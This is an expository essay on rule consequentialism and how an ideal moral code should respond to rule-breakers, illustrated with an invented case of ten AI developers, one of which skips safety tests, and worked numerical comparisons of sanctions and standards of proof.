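# How an Ideal Moral Code Responds to Rule-Breakers, and What AI Developers Should Do About Unsafe Rivals

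## Why an ideal code needs rules about rule-breakers

In moral philosophy, consequentialists judge things by how much good they bring about. Act consequentialists, the best-known kind, judge each act separately and count it as wrong if some available alternative would have done more good. Rule consequentialists count an act as wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would do the most good if people generally took it to heart. Breaking a promise can then be wrong even when breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it, because people are better off living under a code that forbids promise-breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley was arguably the first rule consequentialist. He wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the public good and then shape our conduct by those rules.

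However good a moral code is, some people will reject or break it, so the best code has to cover how everyone else should respond to them. This problem arises in practice wherever several parties share a rule that no authority reliably enforces. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face it when one of them releases a system without the safety tests that its rivals run.

### Hooker's formulation

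Most of the recent debate starts from the version in Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes in full. On this version, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it, and the ideal code is the one with the greatest expected value when the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation have internalized it. Value means well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off. All the burdens of getting people to internalize a code count against it. If two codes tie, the one closer to conventional morality is the ideal one.

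An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), an option with a 40% chance of +5 and a 60% chance of −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. Hooker prefers expected to actual value because he connects wrongness with blame, and it is unfair to blame people for missing benefits they could not have foreseen.

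The phrase "each new generation" keeps old prejudices from counting against a code. In his essay *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker imagines a code of religious toleration and a population brought up to think one religion superior. Retraining those adults would take a great deal of effort. If that effort counted against the code, the prejudice they were taught as children would become a reason to preserve it. So Hooker imagines teaching the code to children who have not yet learned any other.

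### Accepting a rule, complying with it, and paying for it

On Hooker's view, as Smith (2010) summarises it in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, a person who internalizes, or accepts, a code is disposed to follow it and thinks well of others who do. She feels guilt or shame when she breaks it, resents and condemns other people's breaches, and believes that all these reactions are justified. Complying with a rule only requires acting as it says, for whatever reason. A driver who despises the speed limit may comply because of the cameras, while one who accepts it may still speed when late for a flight.

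On this definition, accepting a rule involves some reaction to the people who break it. Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, objects that philosophers list these attitudes without explaining why they belong together, and looks to developmental psychology for the explanation. A child internalizes a rule by taking on the teacher's role, at first aloud and later in inner speech. At around five to seven, children start to regulate other people's behaviour soon after learning the instructions themselves. If Paulson is right, a readiness to correct others comes with learning the rule. That readiness falls far short of a rule about rule-breakers, because it doesn't settle how harsh the correction should be, who should deliver it or on what evidence.

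Early rule consequentialists compared codes by the results of compliance alone. Hooker counts the results of acceptance because accepting a rule has effects beyond the acts that comply with it. For example, people are reassured to know that their neighbours accept the rule against theft, even on days when nobody is tempted to steal. Acceptance can also do harm that is easy to miss. Hooker suggests that, to get everyone to comply with a rule of complete impartiality, teachers might have to weaken people's love for their families and friends until they cared equally but only weakly about everyone. The world would then be apathetic even though everyone acted correctly.

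The other burden is teaching the code, and the argument about punishment depends on it. This burden falls on both teachers and learners, and Hooker explains that it grows with the number of rules, their complexity and how far they go against natural inclination. A rule belongs in the ideal code only if its benefits outweigh the burden of teaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which simple Code A is worth *n* once people have accepted it, and demanding Code B is worth *n* + 5. Teaching Code A subtracts 1 and teaching Code B subtracts 7, which leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2. The simpler code is therefore better overall, even though it does less good once accepted.

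### From full acceptance to partial acceptance

Suppose now that a theorist drops Hooker's "overwhelming majority" and picks the code that would be best if absolutely everyone accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what goes wrong, and the reasoning runs like this:

1. Every adult accepts rules against assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying, so deeply that nobody ever breaks them, and everyone knows this.
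2. A rule about punishment then achieves little or nothing, since there is nobody to deter and nobody to lock up.
3. Teaching the punishment rule still takes time and effort.
4. A code that includes the punishment rule therefore scores lower than the same code without it.
5. So the code that is best for this faultless society contains no rules about punishment.

A moral code without rules for dealing with rule-breakers is useless as guidance for any actual society. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, grant that an ideal world needs no rules for dealing with "reprobates and amoralists", but insist that any plausible moral theory must supply them.

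The argument needs everyone to comply with the code as well as accept it. Smith points out that people who accept a code can misapply it or give in to temptation, so a society of sincere but fallible people would have some use for reproach and apology, and perhaps for fines. The compliance must also come from conviction. If people behaved well because they feared punishment, the punishment rule would be useful even if no one ever applied it. The thought experiment rules out both possibilities by stipulation. It still supports the more modest point that a theorist who tests codes only in a faultless society will not learn how a code should respond to wrongdoing, which is enough for Hooker's purpose.

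Hooker solves this by assuming that most people, but not all, accept the code. Because teaching is imperfect, some of the rest will have learned somewhat different rules. Others will know the right rules but care too little about them, and a few will have no moral motivation at all. With such people in the population, a rule about punishment can deter wrongdoing, keep dangerous people off the streets, and reinforce the code's standards by expressing them. The code includes the rule if these benefits outweigh the burden of teaching and applying it. This assumption doesn't excuse the people outside the majority, who are morally mistaken. Hooker allows for them so that the code can contain rules for responding to them.

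Hooker sets the majority who accept the code at about 90%. He and Fletcher defend this figure as a compromise, close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone but low enough to expose the problems of partial compliance. They concede that these reasons do not require exactly 90%. Michael Ridge considers any single figure arbitrary and would instead average a code's value over every possible level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply that one extreme value can distort an average. For example, one code might be worth 100 whether everyone, half the population or 1% accepts it, while a rival is worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the two lower levels. The rival has the higher average, 101 to 100, although it does worse at every level except full acceptance, which no society is likely to reach.

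Tobia (2018), in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, counts five such proposals, including his own, which weights each level of acceptance by its probability. Other philosophers would drop acceptance rates and choose the code that would be best to teach to everyone, given that the teaching will partly fail. Sauchelli (2024), in *Acceptance based or teaching based rule consequentialism*, concludes that this is no improvement. The dispute matters little for rules about rule-breakers, because only one of Tobia's five proposals, the one that fixes acceptance at 100%, by design excludes people who reject the code.

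Smith raises a harder objection. Assuming that 90% of people accept a code doesn't settle what the other 10% do, and they could reject it in endless ways. She compares two codes in a case where one person accepts the code on offer and another rejects it. If the person who rejects it acts from self-interest, the first code yields 160 units of value and the second 175. If that person follows the prevailing morality instead, the first yields 80 and the second 70. Which code ranks higher therefore depends on the assumption, and Smith sees no principled way to choose between the two assumptions. She thinks this problem is fatal to rule consequentialism unless someone solves it. The problem is especially serious for rules about punishment, because their value depends entirely on the kind of people they are applied to. The threat of a fine may deter someone who would break a rule for profit but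 not someone who sincerely believes the rule is wrong. At the least, anyone who recommends a response to rule-breakers has to say what kind of rule-breaker they have in mind.

### Three questions that a breach raises

A *primary rule* sets out how people should act in the first place, such as "do not steal" or "test a drug before selling it". A *response rule* sets out what people must, may or must not do when someone breaks a primary rule. Some writers call response rules "secondary rules", but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used that phrase for a legal system's rules for identifying, changing and applying its other rules, and international lawyers use it for the general law of state responsibility.

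When one party breaks a primary rule, the others may wonder whether they still have to follow it. Smith discusses Hooker's example of factories on a river that stays healthy if at least 90% of them dispose of their waste elsewhere. If most of them already dump, a factory that pays for clean disposal spends money without saving the river. David Lyons objected in 1965 that a theory that demands this sacrifice is unfair. Hooker reports that Derek Parfit later replied that the best code would itself tell people not to make sacrifices that do no good. But the ban on killing innocent people, as Hooker and Fletcher observe, applies no matter what anyone else does.

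Release clauses are also hard to write. Smith imagines three factories on a river that will be poisoned if two or more of them dump their waste in it. Her code tells each factory to dump if both of the others dump, to burn its waste if exactly one other dumps, and to dump if neither does. All three factories obey this code if they all dump, which poisons the river, but they also all obey it if one dumps and the other two burn, which leaves the river healthy.

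Hooker thinks people may also break *other* rules to prevent a disaster. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he imagines that the only way to reach a nuclear plant in time to prevent an accident is to take someone's car without permission, and he argues that the best code would allow it. This exception applies only when a great deal is at stake, so it doesn't allow people to break a rule for a slightly better result. It also doesn't require a wrongdoer, so taking the car is justified even if the danger comes from a failed valve rather than a saboteur.

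The remaining question, and the subject from here on, is how to treat the violator. Response rules answer it. It is easy to confuse with the other two questions because a sanction often looks like something a primary rule forbids. For example, a fine takes people's money, and a boycott deprives them of trade. But a fine for littering doesn't need a disaster to justify it, and collecting the fine doesn't give the official a right to litter.

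### Ten developers and one norm

Suppose that ten companies develop advanced AI and share a norm of testing each model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. Nine accept the norm, but the tenth skips the tests whenever that is profitable. To use invented numbers, skipping them gains a developer 10 units, because it releases its model sooner and spends less, but the added risk harms everyone else, rival companies and the public together, by 40 units. Each breach therefore causes a net loss of 30 units, even though the company that commits it benefits.

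The example fits Hooker's theory only loosely in places. His 90% refers to people in each new generation, while the example uses nine in ten companies, a much smaller society. The norm stands in for what general rules against endangering others would require of an AI developer. Because a company has no conscience, it accepts the norm in the sense that the people who run it treat the norm as binding, are ashamed when the company breaks it, and object when rivals do.

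The argument about full acceptance also applies to AI developers. Suppose teaching and maintaining a response rule imposes a burden of 3 units. If all ten developers would test from conviction anyway, the rule brings no benefit to offset that burden, so the ideal code omits it. If the tenth would otherwise skip its tests, and stopping that breach is worth 30 units, the rule's expected benefit outweighs the burden once its chance of success exceeds one in ten. The required chance is higher when we include the sanction's burdens on the company that suffers it and on those who impose it.

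On these figures, the tenth developer's breach does not release the other nine from testing their own models. Each developer that tests its model still spares everyone else 40 units of risk at a burden of 10, whereas a factory that keeps its waste out of an already dead river prevents no harm. The breach also does not permit rivals to break into the tenth developer's servers and delete its model, unless the release threatens a real disaster. The nine may still be obliged to respond by criticizing the tenth publicly, ending research sharing with it, or reporting it to a regulator.

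## How to test a proposed rule for responding to violations

When an AI developer skips a safety test, other developers could criticize it publicly, stop sharing research with it, or report it to a regulator. The ideal code might require one of these responses, permit all three, or forbid everything beyond criticism. A rule consequentialist chooses among these rules by comparing how much good each would do, and the result depends heavily on the population she imagines when comparing them.

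### Why universal compliance cannot rank responses

Derek Parfit used pacifism to show how badly a test of a rule can go wrong when it assumes the wrong population. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018) starts from this example. If everyone complied with the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful, so the rule does very well on a test that assumes universal compliance. In the actual world, where some people are violent, it forbids anyone to fight back or protect the weak. The obvious repair is to add that if someone else is violent first, you should defend yourself and others. But if everyone complies with the repaired rule, nobody is ever violent first, so the added clause never applies and the rule has exactly the same consequences as plain pacifism.

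The same goes for every rule of the form "be a pacifist unless someone is violent first, and then do X". X could be calling the police, writing a poem or, in Parfit's example, killing as many people as you can, and the rule would still get the same score as the rule about self-defence. Response rules like X never apply if everyone complies, so a test that assumes universal compliance can't distinguish a good response from a monstrous one. Assuming universal acceptance and counting the burden of teaching doesn't help either, because plain pacifism is then the easiest rule to teach and gets the best score.

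Podgorski also considers whether a tie-breaker could rescue the test. One option is to recommend a response only if every tied rule requires it, but no response qualifies, because the tied rules can prescribe anything at all when someone violates the code. Another, following Hooker, is to pick the tied rule closest to conventional morality. That works where conventions are decent, but it would make massacre a duty in a society whose conventions required it. Perl, in *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), adds that conventions could easily have been different, which makes them an odd foundation for anyone who thinks moral truths are independent of our attitudes. A third option is to pick the tied rule that would do the most good in the circumstances. The code would then tell people to comply until someone doesn't, and after that to do whatever has the best consequences, which in practice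 is act consequentialism because someone always fails to comply. For AI developers, the appeal to convention would be weak anyway, because their industry is young and has few settled customs about how to treat a rival that skips its safety tests.

### A comparison for the ten developers

A useful test therefore has to include some *noncompliers*, people or firms that break a rule of the code. In outline it runs as follows:

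1. List the candidate rules, including the rule of doing nothing.
2. Describe the noncompliers: how many there are, what they do and why.
3. Estimate how many breaches each rule would prevent.
4. Estimate the harm from errors, such as sanctions on innocent parties, and from abuse, such as accusations that a firm makes to hurt a competitor.
5. Add the burdens of carrying out the response and of teaching the rule.
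6. Compare the totals.

The test should specify which people reject the code, not just what percentage do. Podgorski imagines a rule that tells the wealthiest 10% of people to give away half their income. The rule achieves nothing if the 10% who reject the code are the wealthiest, but it has its full effect if they are the poorest. Tobia notes that concentrated dissent can also have very different effects from the same amount of dissent spread evenly. In the case of the ten developers, it matters greatly whether the one that skips its tests is a small firm with an ordinary model or the firm with the most capable model.

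Suppose the tenth developer would commit one breach a year, at a net loss of 30 units, if nobody responded. A measured response, such as public criticism followed by an end to research sharing, stops 75% of these breaches. The most severe punishment the others can inflict stops 90%, but it falls hard on wrongly accused firms, and its targets retaliate. The earlier example used a single figure of 3 units for the burden of a response rule. The table separates the burden of teaching the rule from that of the response itself, and its total is somewhat higher. All the figures are invented.

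| Rule | Remaining breaches | Responding, errors and retaliation | Teaching | Total | Total if everyone complies and nobody makes accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Measured response | −7.5 | −3 | −2 | −12.5 | −2 |
| Maximum punishment | −3 | −20 | −2 | −25 | −2 |

The measured response comes out best. Maximum punishment prevents another 4.5 units of loss from breaches but adds 17 units of burden. The result would change if the figures were different enough. The measured response beats doing nothing as long as it stops more than one breach in six, because its burdens of 5 units are a sixth of the loss from a breach. Maximum punishment beats the measured response only if its errors and retaliation do less than 7.5 units of harm. Someone who favours harsh punishment therefore has to argue that developers would punish the wrong firm rarely enough,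 and guilty firms would retaliate little enough, to keep the harm below that level.

In the last column, doing nothing moves into first place, and the two responses tie at −2 because nobody ever uses either of them. This is another instance of Parfit's tie. The tie depends on the assumption that nobody makes accusations. Even a faultless industry could suffer from mistaken accusations, and the harsher rule would then do more damage.

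The table's scores also rest on the assumption that developers who try to respond in a measured way will succeed. Tobia warns against this kind of assumption. His example has four codes and four ways of teaching and enforcing them. People intend to use the first method but have only a 60% chance of ending up with it, and the other three have chances of 20%, 10% and 10%. The highest value in his table, 10, belongs to Code 2, but only under a method with a 10% chance. Weighted by these probabilities, Code 2 is worth 2.8 and Code 3 is worth 6.4. Tobia favours weighting every uncertain input this way. For the developers, if one attempt at a measured response in five escalates into maximum punishment, that response's score drops from −12.5 to −15, which is still the best of the three.

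### What the noncompliers would do

A response can only deter people who care about the loss it threatens, so the estimate of prevented breaches depends on the noncompliers' motives. Smith's objection about people who reject a code applies here, because her figures showed that the better of two codes can become the worse one when the rejecters follow prevailing morality instead of self-interest. In her example of a rule that debtors must repay all their debts, one rejecter might still repay unless it meant abject poverty, another might think honour requires repaying double, and a third might kill the creditor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enforcement matters much less if the remaining 10% hold a code close to the majority's than if they hold codes that clash with it dramatically.

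The example of the ten developers has this problem. The assumption that a measured response stops three quarters of breaches fits a developer that skips tests for profit, because losing access to its rivals' research can make skipping them unprofitable. But suppose the tenth developer sincerely believes the tests are worthless, and a measured response stops only one in ten of its breaches. The remaining breaches lose 27 units, and subtracting 3 for responding and 2 for teaching brings the total to −32. Doing nothing, at −30, is now slightly better. By Smith's argument, we can't say which rule is best until we settle which description of the tenth developer to use.

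Yeo, in *A Reply to Smith* (2017), answers that the theorist doesn't have to choose between the descriptions. She can assign each a probability and take the expected value, as she already does with every other uncertainty. If the tenth developer is equally likely to be greedy or sincere, the measured response scores −22.25, compared with −30 for doing nothing. It scores better than doing nothing whenever the chance that the developer is greedy exceeds about 10%. Yeo proposes experiments to estimate such probabilities. He adds that Smith's objection would apply equally to laws. Nobody can be sure how many people who break a smoking ban will pay a $500 fine and how many will go to jail instead, but few philosophers conclude that such a law is impossible to evaluate.

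Where the evidence supports no probabilities at all, Yeo suggests using *maximin*, which means choosing the rule whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For the developers, the worst outcome of the measured response is −32 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −30, so maximin has the perverse result that they should let every breach pass, even if the sincere sceptic is a remote possibility. A rough probability is much more useful here. The developers only need to know whether the chance that a rival skips its tests for money is above 10%.

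Yeo's answer is convincing for a choice like this one, where there are few options and someone can study the likely rule-breakers. It is less convincing for a complete moral code, whose value depends on what people would do over generations in a society that has never existed. Even among ten developers, though, motives matter. A sanction that works well against opportunists may be counterproductive against a firm with a sincere objection. Persuasion or better evidence about the tests might achieve more with such a firm.

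### Rules that depend on what others do

Smith's other objection is to codes that make each person's duty depend on what the others do. The three factories on her river can all obey her code by dumping their waste, which poisons the river, or by having one dump its waste while the other two burn theirs, which keeps it healthy. So even if we know that all three accept the code and follow it perfectly, we don't know whether the river survives.

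This matters for ranking codes. Suppose a healthy river is worth 10 units and each factory loses 2 units by burning its waste. Smith's code then yields 0 if all three factories dump, and 6 if one dumps while the other two burn. A simpler code that tells every factory always to burn yields 4. Smith's code is therefore better or worse than the simpler one depending on how many factories dump, which Smith's code leaves open.

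Changing the acceptance rate does not remove the problem. Smith imagines a hundred such rivers, with 90% of factory owners accepting the code. On some rivers all three owners accept it, and each of these groups could obey it in either way. Replacing the conditions with a plain instruction to do as much good as possible does not help either, because the best choice still depends on what the other factories are doing.

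Yeo again weights the outcomes by their probabilities, but he admits that reasoning alone can't determine those probabilities. If we treat the two kinds of outcome as equally likely, the chance of a poisoned river is one half. But any of the three factories could be the one that dumps, which makes four possible patterns, and if we treat those as equally likely, the chance is one quarter. With the values above, Smith's code is worth 3 on the first assumption, which is worse than the simple code, and 4.5 on the second, which is better. Yeo would settle the question by giving groups of people the river problem, telling them to follow the code, and counting how often each pattern occurs. Economists have run similar experiments on contributions to public goods, but without telling participants to follow any particular moral code. Yeo also points out that people tend to solve such coordination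 problems quickly when they can talk to one another.

His reply addresses only the complaint that we can't find out which pattern would occur. Someone who thinks there is no fact about what an imaginary population would do may still object. But for a practical rule, no one could ask for more evidence than experiments and forecasts provide.

A rule for responding to violations can easily fail even when everyone obeys it, because nobody likes to sanction a rival alone. Suppose nine law-abiding developers follow the rule "stop sharing research with a violator if at least four other developers have stopped, and otherwise keep sharing". They all obey it if they all stop, but they also all obey it if none of them stops, in which case the violator loses nothing. A rule that depends only on the breach, such as "stop sharing research with any developer that releases an untested model", avoids this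 problem because it requires all nine to stop whatever the others do, but a developer may have to act alone. If the code makes each developer's response conditional on the others', it should also specify who moves first, or at least require the developers to talk to each other.

### Worlds that nobody can bring about

In all these comparisons, nine developers accept the testing norm. Suppose that in reality only four do, and the other six each skip their tests once a year. Doing nothing then scores −180. If four developers are also too few to deter anyone by withholding their research, the measured response prevents no breaches. It subtracts another 18 units for responding and 2 for teaching, for a total of −200.

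A sensible code would apparently tell developers to respond in this way only if enough of them accept the norm for the response to work. But a test that assumes 90% acceptance rejects this condition, because when nine developers accept the norm, the condition changes nobody's behavior and makes the rule longer and harder to teach. Parfit found the same fault in tests that assume universal compliance, although the imaginary population here includes a noncomplier.

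Podgorski argues that no choice of percentage will fix the problem, because the mistake is to decide what one person ought to do by looking at worlds that differ from ours in more than that person's own choices. He calls this the *distant world objection*. Most rule consequentialists instead think the early versions of their theory went wrong by imagining people who were too good, and have tried to imagine more realistic ones.

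Podgorski's examples use an imaginary device called a utility landmine, which does nothing until a particular condition triggers it and then releases an enormous amount of good or harm. In one example, a landmine will produce endless happiness if 90% of people adhere to the rule "do a jumping jack at noon every day". Another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while fewer than 90% adhere to the rule. A test that assumes 90% adherence selects the rule because of the happiness it would bring. But fewer than 90% actually adhere to it, so the first person to obey it destroys the universe. Hooker's exception for preventing disasters doesn't avoid this result, because Podgorski can stipulate that the happiness comes only if people accept the duty to jump without exceptions.

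The objection doesn't require a harmful landmine. Podgorski calls a landmine a dud if its trigger lies in a world so distant that nobody's actions could set it off or burden others with doing so. Someone deciding what to do would hardly care that a dud existed, or what it would have done in some other world. But on Hooker's theory, a dud can reverse the ranking of codes and so make a permissible act wrong.

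*What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon 2025) gives a version without magical devices. In it, poverty would end if 90% of the people who could afford to give to poverty relief did so. Fewer do, and the people who run the underfunded charities have reacted so vindictively that donations now do more harm than good. Under a test set at 90% acceptance, the well-off should still give. If a theorist lowers the percentage, Salomon can change the story so that charities do harm whenever acceptance is below the new percentage.

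Podgorski finds it arbitrary to test rules only in normal worlds, without landmines, because the peace that universal pacifism would bring is itself a mild, natural landmine.

The objection applies especially to sanctions, because a boycott may achieve nothing until enough parties join it. Another reply is to give the consequences in the actual world priority over those in other possible worlds. But on versions of the theory that count compliance, this leads back to act consequentialism. If the best code required someone to do anything other than the most beneficial act in her exact circumstances, a code with an exception for just those circumstances would do better in the actual world and equally well in all the others.

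Perl tries to remove the distant worlds. On his *Patterned View*, the value of a rule is all the good and bad that actually results from acts the rule classifies as right, and the rule must be general, so that nobody can write in an exception for themselves. Suppose a sheriff could save five people from a lynch mob by framing one innocent person. That act would save a net four lives. But people trust the courts because of a pattern of fair trials, so the good of that trust counts in favour of the rule requiring fair trials, not the rule permitting frame-ups. Duds make no difference on this view because they never produce anything. The view also makes Smith's puzzle about the river easier, because it considers only how factories actually behave. Factory owners may dump their waste if they reasonably believe the river is lost anyway.

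Critics reply that someone may be unable to continue a pattern that actually exists. Suppose two contestants on a game show save the most lives if both press a green button, as every previous pair has done. Today one of them refuses. The other could still save some people by pressing red, but would save nobody by pressing green. Under the Patterned View, "press green" is still the recommended rule because it gets credit for all the lives that earlier contestants saved. Perl could prefer the rule "press green unless someone else presses red", but the critics can add to the example a future disaster caused by someone following that rule. They also point out that a rule permitting only undiscovered affairs would get credit for the lovers' pleasure but no blame for the pain of discovery. Similarly, a rule permitting only undetected sabotage of a violator would get credit for the breaches it stopped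 but no blame for the distrust that follows exposure.

The Patterned View has a further difficulty with rules for responding to violations. If a threat deters every violation, no one is ever sanctioned, so the prevented violations can't be counted as results of sanctioning. Perl does allow rules about dispositions, so they could be counted as results of a standing readiness to respond. But a new industry has little record of responses of any kind, so a theorist who may count only actual results would have to guess at future ones.

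*Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (Perl 2023) separates two objections that these examples mix. The first involves a gremlin that would cause havoc if everyone accepted a certain code but in fact never acts. Perl grants that this is a serious problem for theories like Hooker's, because what people ought to do would change even though nothing about them or the results of their acts had changed. The second involves a gremlin that really does cause disasters. Perl argues that this objection begs the question because it assumes we can tell by reflection how moral truths would shift if the facts were different, which rule consequentialists already have reason to deny. The distinction protects views based on actual patterns more than Hooker's.

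Salomon keeps only a small part of the general test. He treats the question "what if everyone did that?" as an objection that someone is making an exception of herself. She does so if everyone acting as she does in her circumstances would cause disaster or eliminate an important public good. Such unfairness counts against an act but can be outweighed. The objection applies well to the tenth developer if it benefits from public trust that the other nine maintain by testing. It also applies to a developer that relies on its rivals to impose every sanction. But if no developer sanctions anyone, one that holds back is not relying on the others, so the charge of unfairness no longer applies. Salomon's test can therefore explain what is wrong with the breach, but the choice between a mild response and a harsh one would depend on what each would achieve.

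All of these proposals have problems, and a rule consequentialist who keeps Hooker's kind of test still faces the distant world objection. She can reduce its practical effect by scoring each response at several levels of acceptance, including the level she believes is actual. If the measured response scores best when nine developers join in but not when four do, she knows that her recommendation depends on how many will join in.

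### Testing the teaching of a code

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller as defenders of *teaching formulations*, which don't specify an acceptance rate. Under these formulations, the ideal code is the one that would be best to teach to everyone except people with serious cognitive or motivational deficits. The teaching will partly fail, but it only has to work well enough to produce a good degree of cooperation and security.

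In *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem* (2015), Timothy Miller proposes calculating the acceptance rate from the methods of teaching and enforcement, and letting it vary instead of fixing it at one level. Nearly everyone might accept a rule against killing, while far fewer accept a rule about publishing test results. In *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2021), Miller argues that the usual case for counting acceptance assumed compliance was the only alternative, and that the advantages philosophers claimed for acceptance actually favour teaching.

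Suppose that teaching the testing norm to all ten developers has a 70% chance of persuading nine of them, a 20% chance of persuading all ten and a 10% chance of persuading only seven. Each unpersuaded developer would commit one breach a year. Doing nothing then scores −30, 0 or −90 respectively, with a probability-weighted average of −30. If the burden of responding rises in proportion to the number of breaches, the measured response scores −12.5, −2 or −33.5, which averages −12.5. Both averages match the earlier totals because the expected number of breaches is still one a year. They would differ if seven developers deterred a violator less effectively than nine, and the theorist could include that in the forecast.

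Tobia objects that this only moves the uncertainty. No method of teaching guarantees a particular rate of acceptance, so the theorist still has to decide whether to judge a method by its best result, its average or its probable results. He is right, but the move is still worth making for response rules, because the noncompliers are no longer an arbitrary addition to the theory. They are the people whom the teaching failed to reach, and one can ask why it failed and what they are likely to do. That makes Smith's question about the rejecters easier to investigate. It does not answer Podgorski's objection, because no one person can bring about a world in which everyone learns the ideal code, any more than one in which 90% accept it.

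Teaching a code to everyone also makes it public, so its responses have to deter violators that have read it. The tenth developer learns the response rule along with the other nine. It knows what they will do if it skips its tests, and it can look for loopholes in advance. A rule that relies on violators believing a bluff would therefore score badly, as would one that lets rivals decide in secret whom to punish.

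## Establishing that a rule has been broken

The comparisons so far assumed that everyone knew which developer had skipped its tests, but real rivals seldom know this. They see a model released, perhaps without a test report, and they have a commercial interest in believing the worst. A response rule therefore needs a *standard of proof*, which sets how confident people must be that a breach occurred before they respond. Without one, each developer would decide for itself how much evidence is enough, and the most suspicious developer would punish first.

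### How confident the others must be

Suppose that a sanction does an amount of good *G* if the developer is guilty and an amount of harm *H* if it is innocent, and let *p* be the probability that it is guilty. On average, the sanction does more good than harm when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*G* + *H*). If *G* and *H* are equal, whoever imposes the sanction needs to be more than 50% sure that the developer is guilty.

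The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If one wrongful punishment is exactly as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the formula gives a standard of 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which gives 99%.

The standard of proof should usually rise with the severity of the response. To use invented figures again, suppose public criticism does the industry and the public 10 units of good if the target is guilty and 10 units of harm if it is innocent. Criticism then requires at least a 50% probability of guilt. Ending research sharing, which does 20 units of good or 30 of harm, requires 60%, and an industry-wide boycott, which does 25 units of good or 225 of harm, requires 90%. No sanction on the tenth developer can save more than the 30 units a year that its breaches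 lose, but the harm can be far greater than that because a boycott can ruin an innocent company.

If a harsher sanction doubled both the good and the harm, the required probability of guilt would stay the same. But if a breach threatened a catastrophe, so that boycotting a guilty developer would do 1,000 units of good, the required probability would fall from 90% to about 18%. This is dangerous because any firm that wants to hurt a competitor can claim that the competitor's model threatens a catastrophe. A safer code would keep the high standard for punishment and leave urgent protective steps to Hooker's exception for preventing disasters, which doesn't depend on guilt.

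People don't seem to demand stronger evidence for harsher sanctions of their own accord. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, ran a laboratory game in which third parties could punish players for taking from others. How often they punished depended on the quality of the evidence but not on the size of the sanction. If developers behave the same way, the rule has to state the standard of proof for each response. Two or three levels would be enough, and easier to teach than a formula.

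### What a missing report proves

Suppose that developers skip the tests in one release out of ten. The report is missing in 90% of those cases, and also in 20% of the cases where the developer did run the tests, because someone was late or careless or wanted to protect a trade secret. The others then write privately to each developer whose report is missing. Of those that skipped the tests, 80% don't answer. Of those that ran them, 10% don't. For 1,000 releases the numbers are these:

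| | Skipped the tests | Ran the tests | Chance that the tests were skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Report missing | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Report missing, no answer | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Report missing, answer received | 18 | 162 | 10% |

When a report is missing, the chance that the developer skipped its tests is only one in three, below the 50% required for public criticism. Developers that skip their tests are four and a half times as likely to have a missing report, but they are so outnumbered that two-thirds of missing reports come from developers that ran the tests. If the developer also doesn't answer a query, the chance that it skipped them rises to 80%, which is enough to stop sharing research with it but not to boycott it.

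The norm in this example requires a developer to run tests and publish a report. A missing report proves that the developer broke the duty to publish. The others may object to that at once, but they can't claim on this evidence that it skipped the tests.

So the rule should require developers to ask about a missing report before punishing anyone for it. This barely weakens deterrence here. If the others punished every missing report as a skipped test, a developer would face a 90% risk of a sanction if it skipped the tests and a 20% risk if it ran them. If they punish only when the developer doesn't answer, the risks are 72% and 2%. The difference is 70 percentage points either way, so a developer has just as much reason to run the tests, while the number of wrongful sanctions falls from 180 to 18.

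These figures would change once developers knew the rule. If guilty firms learned to send a polite reply, so that only 10% of them stayed silent, silence would leave the chance of guilt at one in three. Whoever sends the query should therefore ask for something that is hard to supply without having run the tests, such as dated results or an outside evaluator who can confirm them. Innocent firms may also stay silent, for instance because their lawyers advise it. If half of them did, silence would raise the chance of guilt only to 44%.

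### Experiments with unreliable evidence

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) tested whether people hold back from punishing when the evidence is poor. They put 192 people, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and could put any part of it into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to every member, so contributing it earned the group 1.6 units in total but left the giver 0.6 units worse off. In most groups, players then saw a figure for what each of the others had given and could spend one unit to take away three from any of them. Depending on the group, the figures were right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and a wrong figure was a random number.

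Players punished more often when the figures were less reliable, the opposite of what the experimenters expected. They punished on 12.8% of possible occasions when the figures were always right and on 25.2% when half were wrong, although each punishment was slightly milder. Average earnings per round fell from 36.7 units to 31.2. Groups with equally bad information but no power to punish earned 35.3, so when the figures were unreliable, the power to punish left people worse off, even though nobody had to use it.

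A 10% error rate did less damage. Players still contributed 16.4 of their 20 units, against 16.8 with perfect information. But in the last five rounds, these groups achieved only 44% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 69% under perfect information, and did not do significantly better than groups that could not punish.

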